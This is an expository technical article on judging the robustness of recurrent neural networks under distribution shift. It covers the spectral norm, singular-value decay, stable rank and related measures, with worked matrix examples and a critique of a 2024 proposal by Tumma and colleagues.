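# Spectral norm and singular-value decay as measures of robustness in recurrent networks

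## Recurrent networks, shifted inputs and singular values

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. The hidden state is all the network keeps of its earlier inputs. Engineers use recurrent networks where a decision depends on recent history as well as the present input, as in steering a vehicle from camera images or playing a video game. But if one camera image is unlike anything in the training data, the hidden state differs from the one a clean image would have produced, and that difference carries into the next step.

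A distribution shift is a mismatch between the inputs a network receives in use and those it saw in training. A network is robust if its behaviour degrades little under such a shift. Testing a network against every possible shift is impossible, so a way to judge robustness from the trained weights alone would be useful. Two properties of the weights that act on the hidden state are candidates. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which those weights can stretch an error, and singular-value decay describes how many directions of error they pass on with appreciable strength.

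### The plain recurrent update

The simplest recurrent network computes its hidden state $h_t$ at time $t$ as

$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + W_{in} x_t + b)$$

where $x_t$ is the current input. The recurrent matrix $W$ has $n$ rows and $n$ columns, $n$ being the size of the hidden state, and it mixes the entries of the previous hidden state. The input matrix $W_{in}$ does the same for the current input, and the bias $b$ adds a constant to each entry. The function tanh then acts on each entry separately and squashes it into the range from −1 to 1. Its slope is 1 at zero and smaller everywhere else, so two different numbers never come out of it further apart than they went in. Training sets $W$, $W_{in}$ and $b$. After training they stay fixed, and the network applies the same ones at every step.

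*Leveraging Low-Rank and Sparse Recurrent Connectivity for Robust Closed-Loop Control* (Tumma, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) lists 20,544 parameters for a plain network with 256 inputs and a hidden state of size 64. Of these, 16,384 are in $W_{in}$, 64 in $b$ and 4,096 in $W$. So $W$ holds only about a fifth of the parameters, but everything the network retains from the past must pass through it.

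### From a darkened image to an error in the hidden state

A network that works from a camera usually sends each image through convolutional layers first (banks of filters that turn pixels into a shorter list of features), and $x_t$ is that list. Suppose that dusk darkens the image, or a smear on the lens blurs it. The features change, and the recurrent part receives $x_t + d_t$ instead of $x_t$. Write $e_t$ for the resulting error, meaning the hidden state with the shift minus the hidden state without it. Just before tanh, the two versions of the network differ by

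$$W e_{t-1} + W_{in} d_t$$

At the first bad image there is no earlier error, so only $W_{in} d_t$ contributes to the error in the hidden state. One step later, the previous hidden state is wrong, and $W$ multiplies its error. If the image at that step is clean, the $d_t$ term vanishes but the $W$ term remains. The update has no correct hidden state to compare against, so $W$ multiplies the remaining error again at every later step.

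A network with one hidden unit illustrates this. Suppose $W = 0.5$, $W_{in} = 1$, $b = 0$, the starting state is 0 and the true input is 0.2 at every step. If the first reading is 0.4 and all later readings are correct, the hidden state after the first step is 0.380 instead of 0.197, an error of 0.183. The error falls to 0.081 after the second step and 0.036 after the third. With $W = 1.5$, the error would grow from 0.183 to 0.188 at the second step, even though the input is correct by then.

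A single number mostly describes how a network with one unit shrinks or magnifies an error. With 64 units, the error also has a direction, and the same $W$ may shrink an error in one direction while magnifying an equally large error in another. Singular values are the standard way to describe this.

### Singular values

A matrix $A$ maps the unit ball, the set of all vectors of length 1 or less, to an ellipsoid, which may be flattened. *Singular Value Decomposition*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Boyd and Lall, defines the singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$ as the lengths of the ellipsoid's semiaxes, sorted from largest to smallest. The output singular vectors $u_i$ are the unit vectors along those semiaxes. The input singular vectors $v_i$ are the unit vectors that $A$ maps onto the semiaxes, so $A v_i = \sigma_i u_i$. The input singular vectors are orthogonal to one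 another, and so are the output singular vectors.

A matrix $A$ acts on any error by splitting it into components along the $v_i$, multiplying each component by its $\sigma_i$, and recombining the results along the $u_i$. In symbols, $A = U \Sigma V^T$, where the columns of $V$ and $U$ are the singular vectors $v_i$ and $u_i$, and $\Sigma$ is a diagonal matrix of the singular values $\sigma_i$. $U$ and $V^T$ only rotate or reflect, which preserves lengths, so all the stretching happens in $\Sigma$.

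The textbook chapter *The Singular Value Decomposition (SVD)* works through an example small enough to verify by hand:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix sends the vector (1, 1) to (3, 9), which increases its length from $\sqrt{2}$ to $\sqrt{90}$, a stretch by a factor of $\sqrt{45}$. It sends (−1, 1) to (−3, 1), a stretch by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$. The two inputs are at right angles and so are the two outputs, so these inputs lie along the singular directions. Every other direction is stretched by a factor between these two. The singular directions are the eigenvectors of $A^T A$, and the stretch factors are the square roots of its eigenvalues, 45 and 5.

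| Quantity | Definition | Value for $A$ |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values | Stretch factors along the singular directions | 6.71 and 2.24 |
| Spectral norm | Largest singular value | 6.71 |
| Frobenius norm | Square root of the sum of squared singular values, which equals the square root of the sum of squared entries | $\sqrt{50} \approx 7.07$ |
| Rank | Number of singular values above zero | 2 |
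| Eigenvalues | Stretch factors along directions that the matrix does not turn | 5 and 3 |
| Spectral radius | Largest absolute value of an eigenvalue | 5 |
| Normalised singular values | Singular values divided by the largest | 1 and 0.33 |

The spectral norm is also the maximum of $\|Ax\| / \|x\|$ over all nonzero vectors $x$. Boyd and Lall define it this way in *Matrix norm*, as the maximum gain of the matrix. It never exceeds the Frobenius norm, which also includes the other singular values. Both norms are defined for the input matrix $W_{in}$ too, but eigenvalues generally are not, because $W_{in}$ is generally not square.

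Singular-value decay is calculated from the last row of the table. Dividing every entry of $A$ by 10 reduces the spectral norm from 6.71 to 0.67 but leaves the normalised values at 1 and 0.33. The spectral norm therefore measures the size of the stretch, while decay measures how the stretch is spread over directions, regardless of its size.

Rank is too coarse for this purpose because it counts every nonzero singular value equally. Boyd and Lall give the example of a 4 by 4 matrix with singular values 10, 7, 0.1 and 0.05. Its rank is 4, but it amplifies errors in two directions and nearly erases them in the other two, and they remark that for some applications one might call it effectively rank 2. Stable rank is one of several ways to quantify this effective rank. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026), a modelling study, counts how many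 of the largest singular values are needed for their squares to add up to 99% of the sum of all the squares. For Boyd and Lall's matrix the count is 2, because the squares of the two large values contribute 149 of a total of about 149.01.

The decomposition also expresses a matrix as a sum of rank-1 matrices $\sigma_i u_i v_i^T$. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) splits the recurrent matrix of a trained network in this way and examines how the network behaves when only the first $k$ terms are kept.

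### Why the spectral norm is not the largest eigenvalue

An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches without turning, apart from a possible reversal. The example matrix sends (0, 1) to (0, 5) and (1, −2) to (3, −6), so its eigenvalues are 5 and 3. No eigenvalue can exceed the spectral norm in absolute value, because the matrix stretches an eigenvector by exactly $|\lambda|$ and stretches no vector by more than $\sigma_1$. But the direction of greatest stretch need not be an eigenvector. Here it is (1, 1), which the matrix also turns, so the spectral norm of 6.71 exceeds the spectral radius of 5.

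A matrix is *normal* if its eigenvectors can be chosen at right angles to one another. For a real matrix, this is equivalent to $A^T A = A A^T$. The singular values of a normal matrix are the absolute values of its eigenvalues, so its spectral norm equals its spectral radius. For other matrices, the two can differ by any amount. The same textbook chapter gives an extreme example, a 4 by 4 matrix whose only nonzero entries are 1, 2 and 3, from top to bottom on the diagonal just above the main diagonal.

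All four eigenvalues are zero, while the singular values are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The matrix triples an error along the fourth axis, although someone who looked only at the eigenvalues would expect it to remove every error at once. The eigenvalues are also sensitive to small changes in the matrix. Changing the bottom-left entry from 0 to 1/60,000 moves all four to a distance of 1/10 from zero, whereas the singular values become 3, 2, 1 and 1/60,000. A singular value never moves by more than the spectral norm of the change to the matrix.

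The literature often blurs the distinction between eigenvalues and singular values. Sengupta and Friston (2018), in *How Robust are Deep Neural Networks?*, write "spectral norm (i.e., principal eigenvalue)" in their introduction, but a page later they use "spectral norm" for the maximum gain, which is the largest singular value. They also say their procedure finds the dominant eigenvalue, but the steps they list multiply alternately by $W$ and its transpose, which converges to the largest singular value. Readers comparing papers therefore have to check the formulas to know which quantity a claim concerns.

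The difference is harmless for normal matrices, but Sengupta and Friston themselves found that trained recurrent matrices are often not normal. They trained plain networks and two gated kinds, LSTMs and GRUs, to add two numbers, classify film reviews and recognise handwritten digits row by row. They computed Henrici's number, which is 0 for a normal matrix and grows the further a matrix is from normal. The plain networks trained on addition scored 1.6 and 2.3 in their two layers. By comparison, the small matrix $A$ above scores less than 1 and still has a gap between 6.71 and 5.

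### Random, worst-case and systematic errors

How much a given $W$ stretches an error depends on the error's direction, and different shifts produce errors in different directions. Sensor noise is random and pushes the features a different way in each image, so over many steps the errors point in many directions. A worst-case error points along the input singular vector with the largest singular value, and the matrix stretches it by exactly the spectral norm. An attacker might aim for that direction, which is why Tumma and colleagues describe the spectral norm as an adversarial measure.

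Systematic errors point in much the same direction each time, so they do not average out. For example, a camera at dusk darkens every image, and a badly calibrated sensor adds the same offset to every reading. How much the matrix amplifies such an error depends on the error's direction. The example matrix could turn a constant error of length 1 into an error of any length between 2.24 and 6.71. Blur does not fit this description neatly, because the same blurring rule produces errors that depend on the content of each image.

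### Open loop and closed loop

The setting in which a network runs matters as much as the kind of error. In open loop, the inputs come from a recording or some other source that the network's outputs cannot affect. For example, when a driving network predicts the steering angle for each frame of a stored video, a bad prediction at one frame does not change the next frame. In closed loop, the network's actions change the inputs it receives next. If the same network steers a real car, a bad prediction puts the car in the wrong position, and the next input shows the road from there.

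Many control networks are trained in open loop and then run in closed loop, usually because they learn by imitation, copying an expert's recorded actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study on a UR5 robot arm, tests a simple imitation policy both with the true state supplied at every step and with the policy's own predicted actions fed back into the system. In the second case, the arm's path departs progressively from the recorded one, though the study describes the deviation as moderate. An error in a recurrent network under closed-loop control can therefore persist through both $W$ and the environment.

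### The 2024 proposal

Tumma and colleagues, at Harvard and MIT, presented the idea of judging robustness by both measures together at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations. They were concerned with agents that learn offline by imitation and then act in closed loop under distribution shift. In conference slides with the same title as the paper, Tumma, Lechner and colleagues (2024) say that an agent should avoid learning spurious long-term dependencies and should be robust to shifts in its inputs. They use the spectral radius of $W$ to address spurious dependencies, since it indicates how far back the network's memory reaches, and the singular values to address shifted inputs. They claim that a smaller spectral norm implies better robustness because it limits how far $W$ can stretch an error, and that faster singular-value decay does too because fewer directions of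 error then pass through $W$ with much strength. The argument places an error of length 1 directly on the hidden state and follows it through one multiplication by $W$, leaving out the convolutional layers and the input matrix for simplicity. To compare decay between networks, they divide each sorted list of singular values by its largest value, so that every curve starts at 1 and differences in overall size don't affect the comparison.

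## One update: the largest error and the average error

Tumma and colleagues make their case for the two measures with a few lines of algebra. They take a hidden state $h$, add an error $e$ of length 1, and compare the two products with the recurrent matrix:

$$W(h+e) - Wh = We = U\Sigma V^T e$$

The hidden state cancels, so the change depends only on the error and on $W$. Write $a_i = v_i^T e$ for the components of the error along the input singular vectors. Since $U$ and $V^T$ preserve length, only the singular values affect the size of the result:

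$$\|We\|^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 a_i^2, \qquad \text{where } \sum_i a_i^2 = 1$$

The squared length is a weighted average of the squared singular values, with weights $a_i^2$. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged, so an error of length 1 comes out no longer than $\sigma_1$. An error along $v_1$ is the worst case, because it puts all the weight on $\sigma_1^2$ and comes out with length $\sigma_1$.

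A plain network then applies tanh, which cannot enlarge the error. So if the input at this step is correct, the error in the new hidden state is at most $\|We\|$. The error can be much smaller when many units are near −1 or 1, where tanh is almost flat.

Tumma and colleagues conclude from this algebra that a smaller spectral norm and faster decay both improve robustness. They also support the claim about the spectral norm by citing the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, which is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. The product of the weight matrices' spectral norms is an upper bound on this constant, so a smaller norm for $W$ lowers the bound. But they concede that the bound is often too loose to be a good guide to robustness, and that computing the constant itself is NP-hard, which rules out an exact answer for networks of realistic size. Training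 can also raise the norms of other weights and cancel this reduction.

The claim about the spectral norm follows from the algebra, at least for one multiplication by $W$. The claim about decay takes more steps to justify. Tumma and colleagues draw $e$ uniformly at random from the unit vectors in their main text, and from an arbitrary distribution over unit vectors in their appendix, but they never compute the average length of $We$, which shows when faster decay helps.

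### The average over random errors

Suppose that $e$ is equally likely to point in any direction. Then no singular vector is special, and every $a_i^2$ has the same mean. The $n$ values $a_i^2$ always sum to 1, so each has mean $1/n$. Putting this into the formula for $\|We\|^2$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|We\|^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sigma_i^2 = \frac{\|W\|_F^2}{n} = \sigma_1^2\,\frac{r}{n}$$

where $\|W\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm and $r = \|W\|_F^2/\sigma_1^2$ is the stable rank. Taking the square root gives the root-mean-square error, $\sigma_1\sqrt{r/n}$. For errors that favour some directions, the weights are unequal and this formula no longer holds.

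The average can be far below the worst case because a random error is rarely close to the worst direction, $v_1$. With 64 hidden units, the mean of $a_1^2$ is 1/64, so a random error of length 1 typically has a component of about 1/8 along $v_1$.

The effect of faster singular-value decay depends on which norm stays fixed. If the spectral norm stays fixed, the largest error does not change, and reducing the stable rank $r$ to a quarter halves the root-mean-square error. If the Frobenius norm stays fixed, the root-mean-square error does not change. The spectral norm is then $\|W\|_F/\sqrt{r}$, so reducing the stable rank to a quarter doubles the largest error and makes the matrix less robust.

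### Four matrices with 64 hidden units

| Recurrent matrix | Singular values | Worst case | Root-mean-square error | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 64 ones | 1 | 1 | 64 |
| Orthogonal, cut to rank 5 | 5 ones, 59 zeros | 1 | 0.28 | 5 |
| Halving | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on | 2 | 0.29 | 1.33 |
| Random, entry variance 1/64 | From near 0 to about 2 | About 2 | About 1 | About 16 |

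A 64×64 orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects, so every error keeps its length. Cutting the matrix to rank 5 keeps five of the 64 rank-1 matrices that add up to it. An error that lies entirely within the five remaining directions still keeps its length, so the largest possible ratio of an error's new length to its old length is still 1. For errors of length 1, averaged over all directions, the mean squared length falls to 5/64 and its square root to 0.28.

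For the halving matrix, the squared singular values are 4, 1, 1/4 and so on, and they add up to 16/3. Dividing by 64 gives 1/12, whose square root is 0.29. The stable rank is 16/3 divided by 4, or 4/3. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers, 2022) proves this for the general case, which includes the halving matrix at $\omega = 1/2$. If each singular value is $\omega$ times the one before, with $\omega$ below 1, the stable rank approaches $1/(1-\omega^2)$ as the matrix grows.

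The random matrix has independent entries with mean 0 and variance 1/64. Its 4,096 squared entries add up to about 64, so its root-mean-square error is about 1. Random matrix theory gives an estimate of its spectral norm. Thibeault and colleagues state that for normally distributed entries with variance $1/n$, the singular values fill the interval from 0 to 2 as $n$ grows. Tumma and colleagues obtain the same limit of 2 for uniformly distributed entries, and their simulations with $n = 512$ agree well.

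Faster singular-value decay does not always mean better robustness. The normalised singular values of the orthogonal matrix never fall, while those of the random matrix fall from 1 to nearly 0. Yet the random matrix is no better on average, and its largest error is twice as large. Both matrices have a squared Frobenius norm of about 64, and the faster decay of the random one comes with a larger $\sigma_1$. Dividing the singular values by $\sigma_1$ hides this difference.

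Normalising also hides how many directions of error grow. A direction grows only if its singular value exceeds 1, and the normalised curve doesn't show which singular values do. In the large-$n$ limit, about 39% of the random matrix's singular values exceed 1, or roughly 25 of 64, while none of the orthogonal matrix's do. The decay curve measures how many directions pass through with a strength comparable to the strongest one, which is not quite "the effective number of directions in which $W$ expands an error".

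The halving matrix's singular values decay faster than the rank-5 matrix's, as measured by stable rank (1.33 against 5), but its average error is slightly larger and its worst-case error is twice as large. Its spectral norm of 2 more than cancels the benefit of faster decay.

Cutting the orthogonal matrix to rank 5 fits the 2024 claim best, because $\sigma_1$ stays at 1 while the stable rank falls. This is close to what Tumma and colleagues do: they initialise the recurrent weights as orthogonal matrices and truncate them for their low-rank networks, which leaves the spectral norm at 1 whatever the rank. Their claim about decay therefore also holds for the average error when comparing ranks at initialisation with no connections removed. Training can change both quantities, so the spectral norm needs to be checked again afterwards.

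### The hidden state passes through the same matrix

The length of $We$ measures only the error, but $W$ also multiplies the useful contents of the hidden state. If the hidden state also points in a random direction, cutting the matrix to rank 5 shrinks the state and the error by the same factor on average, so the error is no smaller relative to the state. Similarly, dividing all of $W$ by 10 divides every error by 10, but also everything the network was supposed to remember.

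Low rank helps in relative terms if training has put the useful part of the hidden state along the leading input singular vectors. Suppose that $h$ lies along $v_1$. The matrix stretches it by $\sigma_1$ and stretches random errors by $\sigma_1\sqrt{r/n}$ in the root-mean-square sense. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1\sqrt{r/n}} = \sqrt{\frac{n}{r}}$$

The orthogonal matrix leaves the ratio of state to error unchanged, while the random matrix raises it by a factor of 2, the rank-5 matrix by 3.6 and the halving matrix by 6.9. The factor rises as the stable rank falls. The spectral norm cancels, so by this measure robustness depends only on singular-value decay.

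But this depends heavily on where the hidden state lies. The halving matrix nearly erases a state along any of its last 50 or so singular directions, and the rank-5 matrix erases 59 directions completely. Dobson and Ragni (2026), in *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks*, treat a low stable rank of the map from all past inputs to the hidden state as a limit on memory. The singular values alone don't show whether the suppressed directions contain noise or information. Finding out requires the singular vectors and a sample of the hidden states that occur in use.

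### Ways to put a number on decay

The normalised curves that Tumma and colleagues compare contain everything about the singular values except their overall size. If two curves cross, it is unclear which matrix's singular values decay faster. Reducing each curve to a single number makes it possible to rank the matrices, but the ranking can depend on which number is used.

Matrices P and Q both have $n = 64$ and spectral norm 1. P has one singular value of 1 and 63 of 0.2. Q is the orthogonal matrix truncated to rank 5.

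| Summary of decay | Formula | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised curve | $\sigma_i/\sigma_1$ against $i$ | Drops to 0.2, then flat | 1 five times, then 0 |
| Stable rank | $\sum_i \sigma_i^2 / \sigma_1^2$ | 3.5 | 5 |
| Participation ratio | $(\sum_i \sigma_i^2)^2 / \sum_i \sigma_i^4$ | 11.3 | 5 |
| Entropy-based effective rank | $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i)$ with $p_i = \sigma_i/\sum_j \sigma_j$ | 60 | 5 |
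| Fitted decay rate | $\omega$ in $\sigma_i/\sigma_1 \approx \omega^{i-1}$ | Poor fit | Poor fit |

P's singular values decay faster than Q's by stable rank, but more slowly by participation ratio and entropy. Stable rank gives the right order for the average error, since the root-mean-square error is 0.23 for P and 0.28 for Q. Each of P's 63 small singular values adds only 0.04 to the sum of squares, so together they add about as much as two and a half singular values of 1. The entropy-based measure counts them almost as full directions because they are numerous and equal.

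Stable rank ranges from 1, for a matrix with a single nonzero singular value, up to the matrix's rank. *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) recommends it over rank for numerical work because it changes continuously with the matrix, whereas rank jumps. Rescaling the matrix doesn't change its stable rank, as *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (2024) notes, and neither do rotations. Stable rank therefore measures only how the singular values decay, so it has to accompany a measure of size.

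For random errors, stable rank also determines the share of the mean squared error that comes out along $u_1$. This share is $\sigma_1^2/\sum_i\sigma_i^2$, or $1/r$, which is 75% for the halving matrix and about 6% for the random matrix. So after one update through the halving matrix, most of the remaining error lies along a known direction, which can help or hurt depending on what the network does with that direction.

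The entropy-based effective rank takes each singular value as a share of their sum and measures how even the shares are. Thibeault and colleagues give some small examples. Five equal singular values followed by zeros have an effective rank of 5. One singular value of 5 followed by nine of 1 gives about 7.9, and raising the 5 to 30 reduces this to about 2.8. The stable ranks of the last two lists are 1.36 and 1.01, so by stable rank even the first of them is nearly one-dimensional. Some papers compute the shares from the squares $\sigma_i^2$ instead. For matrix P this changes the effective rank from 60 to about 35, so values from different papers are comparable only if they use the same version.

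If the shares are the normalized squared singular values, $q_i = \sigma_i^2/\sum_j\sigma_j^2$, the different summaries form a single family. The participation ratio is $1/\sum_i q_i^2$, which *BenchScope* (2026), a paper on measuring the diversity of AI benchmarks, identifies as the exponential of an entropy of order 2. It never exceeds the exponential of the ordinary entropy, which has order 1. Stable rank is $1/q_1$, the limit of the family as the order goes to infinity. For P, stable rank is 3.5, the participation ratio is 11.3, the exponential of the entropy is 35 and ordinary rank is 64. *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (2021) describes how small singular values count more as the order decreases. If all the nonzero singular values are equal, every member of the family equals the rank, so Q scores 5 on all of them.

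### How much random errors differ from one another

The participation ratio does have a use in this setting. The average says nothing about how widely individual errors vary, and the participation ratio fills that gap. For a random $e$ of length 1, the mean of $a_i^4$ is $3/(n(n+2))$, and the mean of $a_i^2 a_j^2$ for two different directions is $1/(n(n+2))$. Expanding the square of $\|We\|^2$ with these values and subtracting the squared mean gives

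$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}\,\|We\|^2}{(\mathbb{E}\,\|We\|^2)^2} = \frac{2n}{n+2}\left(\frac{1}{PR} - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

where $PR$ is the participation ratio. For the orthogonal matrix $PR = n$ and the variance is zero, as it must be, since every error comes out with length 1. For the random matrix $PR$ is about 32, and the standard deviation of the squared error is about 17% of its mean. The participation ratio of the halving matrix is only 1.67, which gives a standard deviation of 106% of the mean. Most random errors come out of the halving matrix shorter than 0.29, but a few come out much longer. A test that averages over many corrupted inputs would miss this difference, which matters if one large error is enough to end an episode.

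In *Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks*, Clark, Marschall and colleagues (2024) divide the participation ratio by the number of units. They get 0.5 for a matrix with independent random entries, the same as 32 out of 64, and 0.18 for the wiring of a fruit fly's central brain, which has 18,028 neurons. In their theory of large random networks that generate their own activity, the number of dimensions this activity occupies depends on only two properties of the connectivity, the variance of the connections and an effective rank related to the participation ratio. The behaviour of single neurons in their model depends on the variance alone, so a change in effective rank shows up only in the joint activity of many neurons. They did not study distribution shift, but their result is a reason to expect that size and decay capture different things even with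 tanh-like nonlinearities and repeated updates.

### Fitting a decay rate

A fitted rate is the most familiar way to describe decay, but it requires the strongest assumptions. If the normalised values follow $\omega^{i-1}$, plotting $\log\sigma_i$ against $i$ gives a straight line with slope $\log\omega$. If they follow a power law $i^{-\alpha}$, plotting $\log\sigma_i$ against $\log i$ gives a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. The halving matrix has $\omega = 0.5$ exactly. No single rate describes the rank-5 matrix, because its values have a flat stretch followed by zeros, whose logarithms do not exist.

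One way around this is to use rates as limits. Thibeault and colleagues show that if the normalised singular values lie between two exponential curves, the stable rank lies between the values for those curves. For example, if the values lie between $0.5^{i-1}$ and $0.8^{i-1}$, the stable rank of a large matrix is between 1.33 and 2.78. For real networks they needed a more flexible curve. They collected the connection matrices of 679 networks, including brains, ecosystems and social networks, and fitted a curve below which 95% of the normalised singular values lie:

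$$\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_1} \leq \frac{(1-x)^{c-2}}{(1+\zeta x)^{b}}, \qquad x = \frac{i-1}{N-1}$$

where $N$ is the number of nodes. The fit gave $b \approx 0.54$, $c \approx 2.3$ and $\zeta \approx 25$. A tenth of the way down the list, this curve has already fallen to about 0.49. The corresponding stable ranks are mostly below 10% of $N$, compared with 25% for a random matrix with independent entries. That these curves took three parameters to fit suggests caution about summarising the decay of a trained recurrent matrix by one exponent.

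### Computing the spectral norm

For a matrix with 64 rows, a computer can find all the singular values almost instantly. For large matrices, or when the norm is needed at every training step, power iteration is cheaper. It finds the direction of greatest stretch by repeated multiplication:

1. Choose a random vector $x$ of length 1.
2. Compute $y = Wx$. The length of $y$ is the current estimate of the spectral norm.
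3. Compute $W^T y$ and divide it by its own length. Use the result as the new $x$ and return to step 2.

Each round multiplies $x$ by $W^T W$, whose eigenvectors are the input singular vectors $v_i$ and whose eigenvalues are $\sigma_i^2$. Before rescaling, $k$ rounds multiply the component along $v_i$ by $\sigma_i^{2k}$. This factor is largest for $v_1$, so $x$ turns towards $v_1$ and the length of $Wx$ approaches $\sigma_1$. The estimate never exceeds the true norm, because $W$ maps no vector of length 1 to a vector longer than $\sigma_1$.

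This can work quickly. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has spectral norm $\sqrt{45} \approx 6.708$. With the starting vector $x = (1, 0)$, the first product is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the first estimate is 5. Multiplying (3, 4) by the transpose gives (25, 20). After rescaling, this vector gives an estimate of 6.672, and one more round gives 6.708.

How quickly $x$ settles on $v_1$ depends on the gap between the top two singular values. Each round shrinks the component along $v_2$, relative to the one along $v_1$, by a factor of $(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)^2$. In the halving matrix this factor is 1/4. In a random matrix the largest singular values are close together, so $x$ takes many rounds to settle. This affects the estimate of the norm less than the estimate of the direction, because the matrix stretches the top singular directions by nearly the same amount. If the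 top singular values are exactly equal, as in an orthogonal matrix, $x$ need not settle on a particular singular vector, but the estimate of the norm is still correct.

Repeated multiplication by $W$ alone, without the transpose, is also called power iteration, but it is a different method. It normally converges to the eigenvector whose eigenvalue has the largest absolute value, if there is a single one, and for the 2 by 2 example it gives 5 instead of 6.708. Tumma and colleagues mention power iteration only in this second sense, when they argue that the spectral radius governs how far back a network's memory reaches.

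Once the spectral norm $\sigma_1$ is known, the stable rank $r$ takes hardly any extra work to compute. It is the squared Frobenius norm, which is the sum of the squared entries of $W$, divided by $\sigma_1^2$. The participation ratio doesn't need a singular value decomposition either, because $\sum_i\sigma_i^4$ is the squared Frobenius norm of $W^T W$. The entropy-based effective rank generally needs the full list of singular values. For very large matrices, Thibeault and colleagues point to randomised algorithms that approximate it.

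## Repeated updates: when an error grows and when it dies out

A network that runs for hundreds of steps multiplies an early error hundreds of times, and not always by the same matrix. The slope of tanh depends on the hidden state and the input, so the effect of an update on a small error changes from step to step. The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the new hidden state with respect to the previous one, describes this effect. Vogt, Shlizerman and colleagues (2020), in *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs*, write it for a plain network as

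$$J_t = S_t W$$

where $S_t$ is a diagonal matrix that contains the slope of tanh for each unit at step $t$. The slopes lie between 0 and 1, so $S_t$ cannot lengthen any vector, and the spectral norm of $J_t$ is at most $\sigma_1$, the spectral norm of $W$. If all inputs after the first error are correct, an error $e_0$ becomes, after $T$ steps,

$$e_T \approx J_T J_{T-1} \cdots J_1 e_0, \qquad \|e_T\| \leq \sigma_1^T \|e_0\|$$

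The bound holds for large errors as well as small ones. The difference between $\tanh(a)$ and $\tanh(b)$ equals $a - b$ times the average slope between the two points, which also lies between 0 and 1. Using these average slopes in $S_t$ makes the approximation exact.

With a spectral norm of 0.9, at most about 0.5% of the error remains after 50 steps. With a norm of 1.1, the bound allows the error to grow by a factor of 117 over the same period. The actual error can't grow indefinitely, because tanh keeps every entry of the hidden state between −1 and 1, so two hidden states with 64 units can never be more than 16 apart.

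### Errors that arrive at every step

A camera at dusk produces a bad image at every step, so new errors arrive before the old ones have disappeared. Let $q$ be the largest length of $W_{in} d_t$, the error that a shifted input adds just before tanh. Then

$$\|e_t\| \leq \sigma_1 \|e_{t-1}\| + q$$

If the hidden state starts out correct, applying this inequality $t$ times gives a geometric sum:

$$\|e_t\| \leq q\,(1 + \sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_1^{t-1}) = q\,\frac{1 - \sigma_1^t}{1 - \sigma_1} < \frac{q}{1 - \sigma_1} \qquad \text{if } \sigma_1 < 1$$

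The total stays below $10q$ for a norm of 0.9 and below $100q$ for a norm of 0.99. The sum also builds up more slowly when the norm is close to 1, reaching 90% of its limit after 22 steps at 0.9 but after about 230 steps at 0.99. At 0.99, a 50-step test could therefore show less than half of the eventual error. At a norm of exactly 1 the bound grows in proportion to time, and above 1 it grows exponentially.

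The same sum appears in *On Generalization Bounds of a Family of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and Zhao, 2019), which bounds the gap between a network's error on its training data and its error on new data from the same distribution. For norms above 1, an earlier bound grew exponentially with sequence length, while theirs grows only polynomially because they use the fact that tanh limits the size of the hidden state. They also point out that norms strictly below 1 have a drawback, because the hidden state itself then fades over time, which limits what it can represent. Their result doesn't cover distribution shift, but the trade-off applies there too.

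An error comes close to the ceiling only if the contributions from successive steps point in nearly the same direction. Suppose the units stay near zero, where tanh is almost linear, and $W$ is 0.9 times the identity matrix. A constant error of length $q$ at each step then builds up to $10q$. Independent random errors of the same length partly cancel, and their root-mean-square total is $q/\sqrt{1-\sigma_1^2}$, or about $2.3q$. At a norm of 0.99 the totals are $100q$ and $7.1q$, so the gap between constant and random errors widens as the norm approaches 1. If $W$ keeps a spectral norm of 0.9 but also rotates the hidden state by 90 degrees at each step, the contributions of a constant error largely cancel and the total settles at $0.74q$.

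Random errors can also accumulate more in some directions than in others. *Stationary covariance spectra of discrete-time non-normal random recurrent dynamics* (Zavatone-Veth, 2026) derives how the accumulated variance is distributed in a network with random Gaussian weights that receives noise at every step. Near the critical point, the variances in the tail of the distribution fall with the inverse square of their rank, so a few directions contain much of the variation.

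### A spectral norm above 1 with errors that die out

A spectral norm below 1 guarantees that errors die out, but they can also die out when the norm is larger. Consider a network with two units and the recurrent matrix

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so the spectral radius is 0.5, while the spectral norm is 2.12. Each unit halves its own error at every update. The second unit also passes its error to the first with a weight of 2, and the first passes nothing back. In the linear case, an error of (0, 1) becomes (2, 0.5), then (2, 0.25), (1.5, 0.125), (1, 0.06) and (0.63, 0.03). The error grows at first because the second unit adds to the first unit's error, then fades as the second unit's own error shrinks.

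| Number of updates $k$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest stretch, $\|B^k\|$ | 2.12 | 2.03 | 1.51 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Bound from the spectral norm, $2.12^k$ | 2.12 | 4.49 | 9.50 | 20.1 | 42.6 |
| Bound after rescaling, $10 \times 0.61^k$ | 6.10 | 3.72 | 2.27 | 1.38 | 0.84 |
| Power of the spectral radius, $0.5^k$ | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The spectral-norm bound is exact for one update but about 68 times too large for five, because it is calculated as if the error pointed in the worst direction before every update. After one update through $B$, the worst error lies almost entirely on the first unit, where the next update halves it.

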